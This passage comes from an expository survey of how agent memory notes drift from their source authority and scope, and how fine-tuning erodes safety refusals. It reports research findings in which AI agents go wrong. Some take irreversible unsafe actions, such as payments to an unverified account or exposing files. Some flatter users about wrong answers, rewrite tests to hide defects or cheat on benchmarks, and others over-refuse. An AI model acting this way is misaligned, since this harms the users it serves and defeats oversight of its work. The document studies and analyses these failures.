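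### When a note loses its source

Suppose the external lawyer ends an email by remarking that partners normally receive contract drafts by email. The assistant writes a note: "Partners receive contract drafts by email." The note repeats the lawyer's claim accurately but omits its source. A month later, the assistant could read it as an instruction from the company's own legal department.

The note has lost its source authority, meaning what a memory can justify given its source. The lawyer's remark can justify telling a colleague what the lawyer expects, but not sending the draft, even if the remark accurately describes how other firms behave. If a summary has also dropped the email ban, as in the first kind of loss, the only remaining text on the subject supports sending.

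Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built AuthMem-Bench to test this problem. They took 50 customer-service conversations and inserted seven types of claim into each, making 350 pairs of histories. In the first history of one pair, the user says their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the same claim appears in a third-party report that the agent retrieved with a tool, and the user never confirms it. Both histories can lead to the note "The user's home city is Asterhaven." A later task depends on this information, but the agent is allowed to act on it only if the user supplied it.

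The researchers tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memory, most of them adapted from existing products. They counted an upgrade when a note gave a claim more authority than its source justified, and found upgrades in 48 of the 49 combinations.

### Why a low upgrade rate can mislead

On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of the claims that the user had not authorised, left out 74.0%, and kept 8.2% with the source intact. So they upgraded about two-thirds of the claims they wrote down.

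A model can have a low upgrade rate because it records few claims. The only combination of model and instructions with no upgrades was one in which GPT-5.5 recorded none of the 350 unauthorised claims, so it had nothing to upgrade. Across all the instructions, GPT-5.5 had the lowest upgrade rate of any model, at 5.2%, but it recorded only 11.2% of these claims and upgraded nearly half of those. An office assistant that wrote no notes about partners would also get a perfect score without learning anything.

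Zhan and colleagues tested whether the models avoided upgrades by writing carefully or by leaving claims out. They marked the claim in each history and told the models to store it. The models then recorded 83.5% of unauthorised claims, up from 25.3%, and upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When the researchers added an instruction to preserve who had said what and whether the user had agreed, the models still recorded 82.5% of the claims, but upgrades fell to 9.9%. About one in eight of the recorded claims still lost its source.

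### Storing authority as a label

Keeping the source in the text of a note gave only weak protection. In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues gave seven models prewritten notes and measured what the models did with them. When a note omitted its source, the models took the action in 50.3% of unauthorised cases and 49.4% of authorised ones, and had no way to tell the two apart. When a note named the source of a claim, such as a third party's report, they still took the unauthorised action 40.5% of the time.

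A separate authority label worked much better. The software marked each note as *authorised* if the claim came from the user, *attested* if it came from the assistant and *unendorsed* if it came from a tool. The instructions allowed the models to take the details of a consequential action only from authorised notes, unless the user confirmed them. The share of unauthorised actions that the models took fell to 5.8%, or 2.7% if the note also described its source, while they completed 53.9% of the authorised actions. One smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took 13.4% of the unauthorised actions with both the label and the source description.

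The researchers also tried a general warning that memory might be unreliable, similar to the "for reference only" instruction that partly restored caution in Shao and colleagues' agents. The warning reduced both authorised and unauthorised actions to about 26%, so it did not help the models choose when to act.

In these tests, the researchers provided the correct labels, but they also built a complete system that had to produce its own. One model wrote the notes, and another identified the message each note came from. Ordinary code then turned the sender's role into a label and stored it with the note. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% (59 of 350) to 0%, and the number of authorised tasks completed hardly changed, from 139 to 140 of 350.

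That last figure is low partly because the system had recorded only 256 of the 350 authorised claims, and a label can't recover a claim that was never recorded. The agent also failed at least 116 tasks for which the system had recorded the claim. The observed rate of unauthorised actions was zero, but the 350 pairs came from only 50 conversations, so the true rate could still be a few percent.

With labels, the assistant could keep the lawyer's remark without treating it as an instruction. When asking a colleague what to do, it could mention that the lawyer expects drafts by email. If the remark had no label, the assistant would have to either forget something useful or obey someone who has no authority over it.

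### What labels miss

A label based only on the sender's role is too coarse for an office, because it treats everything a user says as authorised. A junior employee may decide how the assistant sorts her own mail, but she can't lift the ban on outside email. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes ranking claims by how far they bind the agent, from descriptions and attributes through preferences to rules and permissions, and limiting what each source can establish. The employee could establish a preference but not a permission. The software checks these limits before it ranks memories for retrieval, so a remark can't gain authority by closely matching the request.

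A further difficulty is that summaries combine text from several sources. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives a memory derived from others the lowest authority found among its sources, and only its owner can raise that authority. If the owner later withdraws trust in a source, every memory derived from it becomes invalid. The design also counts the model as a source with the lowest authority, since other text can influence what it writes. A model's restatement of the email ban would therefore count only as evidence that a ban exists, which is another reason to keep the original rule outside the summary.

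Even a note with the right source can be wrong about what the source permitted. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested memories of permissions that changed over time, with no attacker involved. In one case, a manager let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limited the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model updating the memory took this as a change to the permission, and the agent ordered the refreshments.

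Errors like this built up when a model repeatedly updated its previous notes. Across purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks, agents carried out an average of 27.7% of unauthorised requests when they relied on structured records that a model had updated piece by piece, compared with 0.8% when the model had written the records in one pass from the full history. Once a false permission was in memory, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials, but in only 1 of 390 trials after the researchers corrected the memory. The agents were following their records, so training them to be more obedient would not have helped.

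Cerruti and colleagues then tried a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions whose records also cited a colleague. It also let through permissions that cited the right person but had the wrong scope or were no longer in force.

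The agent's own history can also create false permissions. When the researchers fed a log of the agent's decisions back into its memory, the models created 171 permission records that cited only that log. When the researchers used neutral updates instead, the models created 4. The office assistant might similarly treat "Sent draft to partner" as evidence that it may send drafts to partners.

Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates worked better than filtering. It reduced unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones, although the model had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit could be brief, as in one purchasing test where the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. The office assistant would therefore do best to consult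 the original messages just before a consequential action such as sending a contract. The company would have to keep those messages, because a rebuild can't recover a ban or the withdrawal of a permission if the only surviving summary left it out.

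## Why do lessons from one task override caution in another?

An agent can misuse a note even when the note is accurate and keeps its source. The office assistant had permission to skip checks on meeting invitations, and it relied on that permission to send a partner a signed contract without checking. It applied the permission outside its scope, which is the range of situations in which a remembered preference, permission or procedure is warranted. If a manager gave the permission, she had the right to do so, and the problem isn't lost source authority.

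Liang and colleagues call this failure the memory trap. Their definition requires the earlier interaction to be benign, meaning that it neither requested nor rewarded the harmful behaviour that followed, so a filter for malicious content would find nothing in it to block.

### Notes written too broadly and notes applied too broadly

The definition compares three sets of situations. For an earlier interaction *H* and a memory *m* of it:

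- sc(*H*) contains the situations in which the lesson from *H* is warranted.
- sc(*m*) contains the situations that the wording of the memory covers.
- sc(π, *m*) contains the situations in which the agent π actually acts on the memory.

The agent goes wrong in a situation *x* if *x* is in sc(π, *m*) but not in sc(*H*). If *x* is also in sc(*m*), the error is overgeneralisation at writing, because the agent followed a note that was too broad. For example, "Partners need no confirmation" also covers contracts. If *x* is not in sc(*m*), the error is overgeneralisation at use, because the agent stretched a note beyond its wording. For example, the note might mention only meeting invitations, but the assistant sends the contract without confirmation.

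A minimal example isolates the effect of a badly written note. Acting directly is right in one context, *c*₀, and harmful in every other. The agent can write either of two notes:

*m*(full) = (act, *c*₀)

*m*(gist) = (act, ·)

The dot means that the note specifies no context. An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm with the full note. With the gist, its rate of harmful actions is *P*(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the probability that a new task falls outside the original context. If the assistant's next 100 messages to partners are 90 invitations and 10 contracts, it sends no unchecked contracts with the full note and 10 with the gist. The gist treats different cases as the same, similar to the effect of low vigilance in adaptive resonance theory, a theory of how networks form categories.

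Real agents can do worse than the formula's estimate, because they may also apply the full note to cases it doesn't cover. But acting directly is harmless in many real contexts, so the formula can overstate the damage.

### Permission from small chores

In their first experiment, Liang and colleagues put each model through 120 sessions, pairing each of 20 small coding chores with each of six ways of telling the agent not to ask. They then tested the agents on 300 simulated high-stakes scenarios, half in coding and half in everyday life. In 200 scenarios, inspecting the situation revealed a reason to ask the user. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. A model judge rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median of 2 and the scenarios a median of 9.

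The notes raised the rate of unsafe actions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from below 1% to as much as 81%, and the effect was about as large in everyday tasks as in coding. The Sonnet 4.6 note that ended "Just proceed" came from a request to delete some benchmark results. In all ten runs with that note loaded, the model applied a configuration that sent about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. It never did so without the note. The note also led it to cancel a home care visit at which someone received glaucoma drops, without mentioning that the relative who would be there was not trained to give them.

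The low baseline came from both training and the system message, which in every scenario told the agent to be careful with risky or irreversible actions and to check with the user "when warranted". The notes overrode both the instruction and the trained habit. The phrase "when warranted" may have made this easier, since an agent could take a note as the user's view of when checking is warranted.

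The notes also stopped agents from running checks that would not have bothered anyone. One note by Opus 4.7 explicitly allowed a quick, silent safety check. With that note loaded, the model still removed an access-control step from a storage system as its first action in all ten runs, exposing confidential case files to every reader on the account.

Even a stated priority made the agents less cautious in other tasks. When users said "you should prioritize speed here" during a chore, only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the priority to that task. The notes raised the rate of unsafe actions to 51–72% for Sonnet 4.6 and 13–28% for Opus 4.7, although the users had said nothing about skipping checks.

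### Requests for kindness or criticism

Another experiment tested whether notes distort an agent's judgement of a user's work. Some scripted users described a painful event, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness. Others described a setback and blamed it on people who had reassured them instead of correcting them. Five Claude models wrote notes about these users, then reviewed their mathematics, arguments and poems in later sessions.

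After the requests for kindness, every model became more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker of two. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 21% to 55%. The effect on mathematics was smaller. The same model missed the error in 29% of incorrect solutions, up from 22%.

Some of this happened because the model applied notes too broadly when using them. One Opus 4.7 note about a user who had failed an exam included advice to be warm "when they're venting or hurting". The user later submitted a probability problem with the answer 12/221. The model correctly calculated 66/1326, which equals 11/221, but told the user that 12/221 was right.

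This differs from ordinary sycophancy, in which the user usually states a position in the current message. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for this failure, calls it memory-induced sycophancy and notes that not all use of memory is sycophantic. The model could reasonably remember to be gentle with this user if it still corrected the fraction.

Requests for strict feedback had the opposite effect. Without memory, the models asserted flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With notes, the rate rose to 65% for Sonnet 5, 60% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. It was reasonable for the models to remember the request, since some of these users plausibly wanted strictness in future reviews too. But they wrongly treated a wish to hear about real errors as a reason to report errors that didn't exist.

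### A correct repair in the wrong place

In the third experiment, Liang and colleagues gave agents a small code repository with a failing test. The code was correct and read-only, and the test was out of date, so the right fix was to update the test. Over ten such sessions, agents built up notes such as "Fix the test to match solution's actual behavior."

The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the code was a broken safeguard. In one case, a function gave administrator rights to any unknown role. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the fault. Opus 4.7 instead rewrote the test to assert that an unknown role may delete data. The rewritten test passed, and it would fail if anyone fixed the code.

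With notes, Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 82% of episodes, up from 3% without memory. Opus 4.7 hid it in 77%, up from 12%, and Opus 4.8 in 41%, up from 5%. Both Sonnet models hid more than half of the defects when given a note from just one repair session.

The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions prohibited modifying the tests. Notes raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 19 for Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model, barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

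Fable 5's result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers stopped runs after 300 messages and counted those runs as not cheating. Among the runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34% with notes. The figures imply that it also finished fewer runs with notes. Opus 4.8 apparently finished more runs with notes, and its cheating rate among finished runs rose from 60% to 95%. Comparing only finished runs is also imperfect, because memory affected which runs finished.

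### Would a full transcript be safer?

If badly written notes were the only cause, an agent could avoid the problem by keeping the original conversation. A raw transcript covers only the interaction it records, so any unwarranted action it causes comes from the agent overgeneralising when it uses the transcript. Liang and colleagues tested each model with its own transcripts as well as its own notes. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe actions in the 200 scenarios where the agent should have asked the user.

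| Model | No memory | Transcript | Self-written note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <1 | 33 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | <1 | 17 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 11 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | <1 | 2 | 5 |

Transcripts were usually safer than notes, but agents using them still acted unsafely at times. The difference was largest when the agent had a single item to deal with, where Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. In 47 other scenarios, the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. For example, one batch of disability assessments wrongly marked a blind man's status as unconfirmed because the request for evidence had been sent to him in a format he could not read. Here, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either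 kind of memory, and transcripts led to slightly more harm than notes for both Opus models.

The researchers don't know why batches are different. Besides the remembered permission, the word "reviewed" may give the agent another reason not to check. But batch tasks also differ from the others in several other ways.

With test repairs, transcripts did much less harm than notes. Sonnet 5 hid 82% of defects with notes but only 1% with transcripts. Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, hiding 45% with transcripts, compared with 11% without memory. Keeping the original messages is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect the limits they state.

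The table also suggests that newer models handle permissions better, but this improvement did not appear in the other experiments. Opus 4.8 was much safer than Opus 4.7 here, yet it cheated most on ImpossibleBench with notes. Fable 5 was the safest model here but still rejected more than half of the sound arguments after requests for strictness.

### Why this is not forgetting

These agents still had their caution. Their weights and instructions were the same with and without the note, and they behaved cautiously whenever the note was absent. Of the four conditions a lesson must meet to keep mattering, the caution met the first two, since the agents still had it and it was available for the decision. It failed the third because the agents acted on the note instead.

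Some agents recognised the problem but followed the note anyway. Opus 4.7 rewrote the test that would have caught the permission bug, then described the bug as a real security issue. Opus 4.8 first observed that an ImpossibleBench task was unlike the repairs in its notes and left the contradictory test alone. When its submission failed, it decided that the task matched its "recurring-task pattern exactly" and edited the test. Sonnet 5 dismissed the instruction not to modify tests as boilerplate.

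A memory from one task can override caution in another by acting on the model like an instruction. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how personal preferences change the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. In one case, a user's habit of skimming novels led an agent to choose quick validation instead of thorough validation before merging a large product catalogue. In Llama 3.3 70B, such memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to favour speed. When the researchers shifted the activity in the opposite direction, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases where memory had led it to choose the wrong one.

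Retraining the office assistant to remember its commitments would therefore fix the wrong problem. Deleting the overbroad note should restore its caution, but it would not recall a contract the assistant had already sent.

### Why reading the notes is not enough

A company may not be able to identify dangerous notes by reading them. Liang and colleagues had a model rate the scope of 599 permission notes on five levels, from 0 (one action on one occasion) to 4 (a general permission that included irreversible actions affecting others). The model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by two levels on average. But these ratings did not reliably predict what agents would do. Notes at level 2 or below led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes at level 4.

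A level 2 note could still be too broad, since the typical instruction was at level 1. Wording also made some difference. When Sonnet 4.6's memory file already held a long profile of the user's hobbies, the model wrote fewer standing rules and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, although the standing rules it did write were as harmful as before.

GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, wrote narrower notes. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Its notes still increased unsafe actions in every autonomy comparison, and its test-repair notes increased how often it hid defects, from 36% to 96%. Even if a note mentioned only meeting invitations, an auditor would still need to test what the assistant does with a contract.

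### How far the results reach

The scenarios were deliberately outside the scope of each memory, so the rates measure how an agent behaves with a misleading note in view, not how often this happens in ordinary use. The histories were short and scripted, and the software loaded every note automatically. An agent that searches thousands of records might never retrieve a note about deleting benchmark results when it handles a payment. Also, five of the six models came from one family.

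Dabas and colleagues tested a wider range of models on 105 professional tasks, using eight models that included ones from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot. Preferences from the user's private life shifted between 38% and 83% of the critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. This happened even when each memory stated its personal context. When the researchers instead used three common memory systems, these often removed that context and stored the preference as a general instruction. Overgeneralisation therefore occurs outside the Claude family too, both when memories are written and when they are used. But these results were also worst cases, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the tasks to maximise the effect.

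### Can software keep a lesson within its scope?

Liang and colleagues propose training models to record who gave a permission, for what task and on what occasion, and to treat remembered preferences as evidence, not instructions, when the stakes are high. They also propose a guard in the agent's software that would store each memory with its scope and require the user's approval before the agent took an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They tested none of these proposals. The guard looks the most promising for the office assistant, because it would work even if the model failed to distinguish a contract from an invitation. It would still need a reliable way to recognise irreversible actions.

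*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter meant to predict the harm a memory would do before the system stores it. The system generates three possible future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where applying it would be risky. It answers each request with and without the memory, and model judges assess whether the memory made the answer better or worse. The system stores the memory if the average score is positive and rejects it if negative.

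For example, the assistant might try to store the memory "Partners need no confirmation." The memory would score +1 for helping with a meeting invitation and 0 for leaving an unrelated request unchanged. If the invented risky request involved a contract and the assistant skipped the check, the memory would score −1.5 on that request. The average would be (1 + 0 − 1.5)/3, or about −0.17, so the system would reject the memory. If the risky request failed to expose the problem and the memory scored 0 on it, the average would be about +0.33, and the system would store the memory.

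The system often missed the danger. It made the right decision on 75.2% of 1,079 candidate memories for chatbots, compared with 72.2% if it had stored everything. Users had objected to 31 memories because the chatbot might apply them in the wrong context, and the system rejected only 4 of them. This kind of filter must also keep or discard a whole memory, though it is often better to keep the memory and limit when it applies. The tests did not involve agents taking actions.

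A filter can instead select which memories to load for each request. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026), a model assessed retrieved memories against the current question, and ordinary code then selected which parts to load. This reduced the rate at which preferences influenced answers outside their scope from 33.3% to 25.3%, while a simpler relevance filter reduced it to 22.7%. Both filters also removed useful memories. Failures to apply an appropriate preference rose from 14.7% to 20.0% with the first filter and to 22.7% with the simpler one.

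Leaving memories out seems to work better than changing how the software presents them. Liu and Ding found no robust difference between two ways of labelling and arranging the same memories. Dabas and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of degraded settings for GPT-5.4 from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that grouping memories under headings such as health and finance reduced leakage between areas of a user's life by an average of 8.8 percentage points, but memory-induced sycophancy stayed at around 95%. Headings probably wouldn't help the assistant much, because invitations and contracts would both come under "partners".

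The assistant could also ask the manager what she meant, but the choice of examples matters. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni and Shahid, 2026) examines settings screens that confirm a memory rule by showing one use it allows and one it blocks. For one typical rule, 36 of the 39 possible pairs included a blocked example that every available rule would have blocked, so that example could not show which rule the person had chosen. In a pilot with 20 of the researchers' friends and classmates, 10 wrongly predicted or were unsure what their own rule would do. If the assistant asked the manager to confirm that it may send invitations but not passwords, she would probably agree, but her answer would not settle the question of contracts.

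## Can safety training survive further training of the model?

Deleting an overbroad note restores an agent's caution only if the model itself is still cautious. Fine-tuning the office assistant's model (training it further on a small, specialised set of examples) could weaken its habit of asking first, even if the examples were ordinary emails to partners.

Most experiments on this problem test whether models with 2 to 9 billion parameters still refuse harmful requests after further training. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens this refusal badly. Mixing safety examples into the new training can prevent most of the loss, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests. These experiments don't test a habit of asking first, so applying their results to that habit is an inference.

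### How new learning damages old learning

Catastrophic forgetting occurs because old and new learning share the same weights. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces its study to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Researchers have since reported it in image classifiers, large language models and systems that learn from rewards.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient of the loss lists how fast it would rise if each weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, and the step size η sets how far. If *g*(old) and *g*(new) are the gradients for an old and a new task, a small step on the new task changes the old loss by about

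Δ*L*(old) ≈ −η *g*(old) · *g*(new)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. When it is positive, learning the new task also helps the old one, and when it is negative, the loss on the old task rises.

*GradShield* (2026) uses this rule to screen training data, treating an example as harmful if the update it causes would lower a safety score. The rule is an approximation, and *ASCENT* (2026) shows that the error grows with the square of the update's size.

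A network with two weights is enough to show the damage. Its answer to an input (*x*₁, *x*₂) is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. With weights (0.5, 0.5), it correctly answers 1 to the old input (1, 1). The new task is to answer 0 to the input (1, 0), but the network answers 0.5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or (0.5, 0). One step of size 1 moves the weights to (0, 0.5). The network now answers the new input correctly, but its answer to the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

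The fall in the old answer equals the step size (1) times the new error (0.5) times the inner product of the two inputs (1), which is the first-order rule applied to that answer. The old loss rose from 0 to 0.125, but the same rule applied to the loss would have predicted no change, because the network already fitted the old input perfectly and *g*(old) was zero.

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the missing term. When the old loss is at a minimum, a small step raises it by about (η²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*, where η is the step size, *g* is the new gradient and *H* describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. In the example, this gives exactly 0.125. A model that has learned its refusals thoroughly can therefore pass a first-order check and still lose them.

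The two tasks are compatible because the weights (0, 1) give the right answer to both. Training on both examples together finds those weights, but training on the new example alone stops at (0, 0.5) because that example gives no reason to raise the second weight.

Some new learning does no damage. If the new input is (1, −1) and the right answer is 1, fitting it moves the weights to (1, 0), and the answer to the old input (1, 1) is still 1. Both weights changed by 0.5, more than before, but the old answer stayed the same because the inner product of the two inputs is zero. The damage depends on how much the new learning overlaps with what the old answer relies on.

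The overlap is common in real models. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for a user's task and for safety opposed each other in a large share of fine-tuning steps. Choosing training data to avoid such conflicts, as the company might by screening its emails, gives only partial protection. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B that initially complied with none of a set of harmful requests. After training on 100 random harmless examples, it complied with 83% of the requests. When the researchers instead chose the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, it still complied with 54%.

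### Training without overwriting

Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training. If the two-weight network fits the new and old examples in turn, its answer to the old example is 0.5 after the first round, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and its weights approach (0, 1). Replay needs suitable old examples, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not have the developer's training data.

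Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old examples during the new training. It starts by estimating how sensitive the model's old answers are to each weight, which gives an importance *F*ᵢ. It then trains on the new task with a penalty for moving important weights away from their old values θᵢ*:

*L*(θ) = *L*(new)(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

A larger λ protects the old task more and allows less new learning. In the two-weight network, both weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, training ends with the weights at (0.25, 0.5), so the network outputs 0.25 where it should output 0, and 0.75 where it should output 1. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that raising the second weight would make up for lowering the first.

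Gradient projection changes the direction of each training step. A version called A-GEM computes the new task's gradient and the gradient on some stored safety examples. If their inner product is negative, it subtracts the conflicting part:

*g*(new) − [*g*(new) · *g*(safe) / ‖*g*(safe)‖²] *g*(safe)

The resulting gradient has an inner product of zero with the safety gradient, so a small enough step should leave the safety loss roughly unchanged. A-GEM would not help at the first step of the example, where the old gradient is zero. Another version protects the directions that the old answers depend on, which here is the single direction (1, 1). Removing that direction from (0.5, 0) leaves (0.25, −0.25). Steps against this gradient lower the first weight and raise the second by the same amount, leading to weights of (0, 1).

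Separate adapters leave the original weights frozen. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA* and trains only *B* and *A*, which are much smaller matrices. Training can still damage the old behaviour, because the model's behaviour depends on the sum. For example, adding an adapter of (−0.5, 0) to the frozen weights (0.5, 0.5) gives the same damaged answer as before. An advantage of adapters is that switching them off restores the old behaviour. But this also removes what the adapter learned, and the office assistant would need both its new knowledge of partners and its old caution for the same email.

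In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared these remedies by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with measures of truthfulness and freedom from bias. The other column gives average performance on the three new subjects. Every method in the table used LoRA adapters.

| Method | Safety | New subjects |
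|---|---:|---:|
| Before further training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Adapters kept orthogonal to earlier ones | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Gradient projection | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Keeping adapters orthogonal probably helped so little because it protects earlier adapters, whereas the refusals were in the original weights. SafeAnchor uses 500 calibration examples to find the directions in the adapter weights that matter most to safety, and removes most of each task gradient's component along them. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on safety examples. After training on each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests, and if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, it trains briefly on safety examples again. The score does not cover refusals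 of harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing too much.

### How well does replay preserve refusals?

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, ran the most direct comparison of continual-learning methods. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely according to an automated judge, averaged over three test sets.

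The most consistent method tested, Dark Experience Replay (DER), replays safety prompts and trains the model to match the output scores it gave them before fine-tuning. By default, the replayed prompts equalled 5% of the new data. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on harmless data, where the task score is the percentage of new problems solved.

| Method | Attack success, maths | Maths score | Attack success, code | Code score |
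|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

EWC did poorly on both sides of the stability-plasticity dilemma. Most of the safety loss from training on mathematics remained, and EWC prevented most of the learning of code. The safety loss also depended on the task. Plain fine-tuning on film reviews led to an attack success rate of only 6.2%.

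DER protected the model better than A-GEM when the new data contained harmful material. With 10% harmful examples mixed into the mathematics data, the attack success rate was 76.7% after plain fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. But DER also increased over-refusal. The DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, compared with 1.3% for the plainly fine-tuned model. Using 50 safety examples instead of 250 raised DER's attack success rate to only 3.5%, so the method doesn't need much safety data.

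Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, distinguished two forms of replay. One trains the model on written example answers, such as refusals. The other, DER, trains it to match the original model's outputs. The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, with 5,000 examples each. The replay set had 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless ones paired with helpful answers.

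Plain fine-tuning made both models less safe in all six possible task orders. On average, attack success rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Task order mattered a great deal. Right after training on science questions, Llama's rate was 10.4% if that task came first but averaged 47.7% if it came last. Testing a fine-tuning job on its own can therefore miss damage that appears only when the job follows another.

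The researchers compared all the forms of replay in three of the six orders. In the table, "harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, and "harmless" is the percentage of difficult harmless requests it refused. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, harmless | Llama, harmful | Llama, harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
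| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Example answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Original outputs | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Matching the original outputs keeps whatever behaviour the model started with. This may explain why DER looked so much better in Alssum and colleagues' study than on Mistral. Their model had just had thorough safety training, whereas Mistral complied with half of the harmful requests from the start. Training on example answers made Mistral much safer than it was at the start, but it then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests.

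Scores on the new tasks barely changed under any form of replay, so a company that checked only those scores would miss the over-refusal. Replaying equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples reduced over-refusal by 11 to 15 points in two task orders on Mistral, but it also raised attack success by 1 to 6 points. Automated judges produced all of these rates, and no human checked the judges for errors.

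The choice of safety examples also matters. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. In preliminary tests, refusals of harmful requests worked better than other kinds of safety example, so their behaviour-aware sampling uses only these refusals. One version draws them evenly from different categories of harm.

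They rated the harmfulness of answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 4. The score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones and 1.19 with 150 chosen by this version. A separate set of attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time with 150 random examples and 20.4% with 150 chosen ones. With 1,000 examples the difference almost disappeared (7.1% and 6.3%), so careful selection is mainly useful when safety data is scarce. Helpfulness stayed about the same in their tests, but the model refused more harmless requests as they added safety examples.

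Pham and colleagues' abstract reports that 0.05% extra data reduced harmfulness by 41%, but the matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5%. Their experiment shows that safety examples make the resulting model safer, but because they report no safety score from before the fine-tuning, it doesn't show how much earlier safety training those examples preserved.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares models trained to be less influenced by cues in a prompt with models that never had that training. After harmless fine-tuning, the influence of cues grew again in the trained models, but it also grew in the others. For the Gemma models, subtracting the increase seen in the models without the training left no clear sign that the training had worn off.

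### Were the lost refusals erased or suppressed?

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may have lost what it learned from safety training, or it may retain that learning but fail to use it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for the second case and included safety training among its examples.

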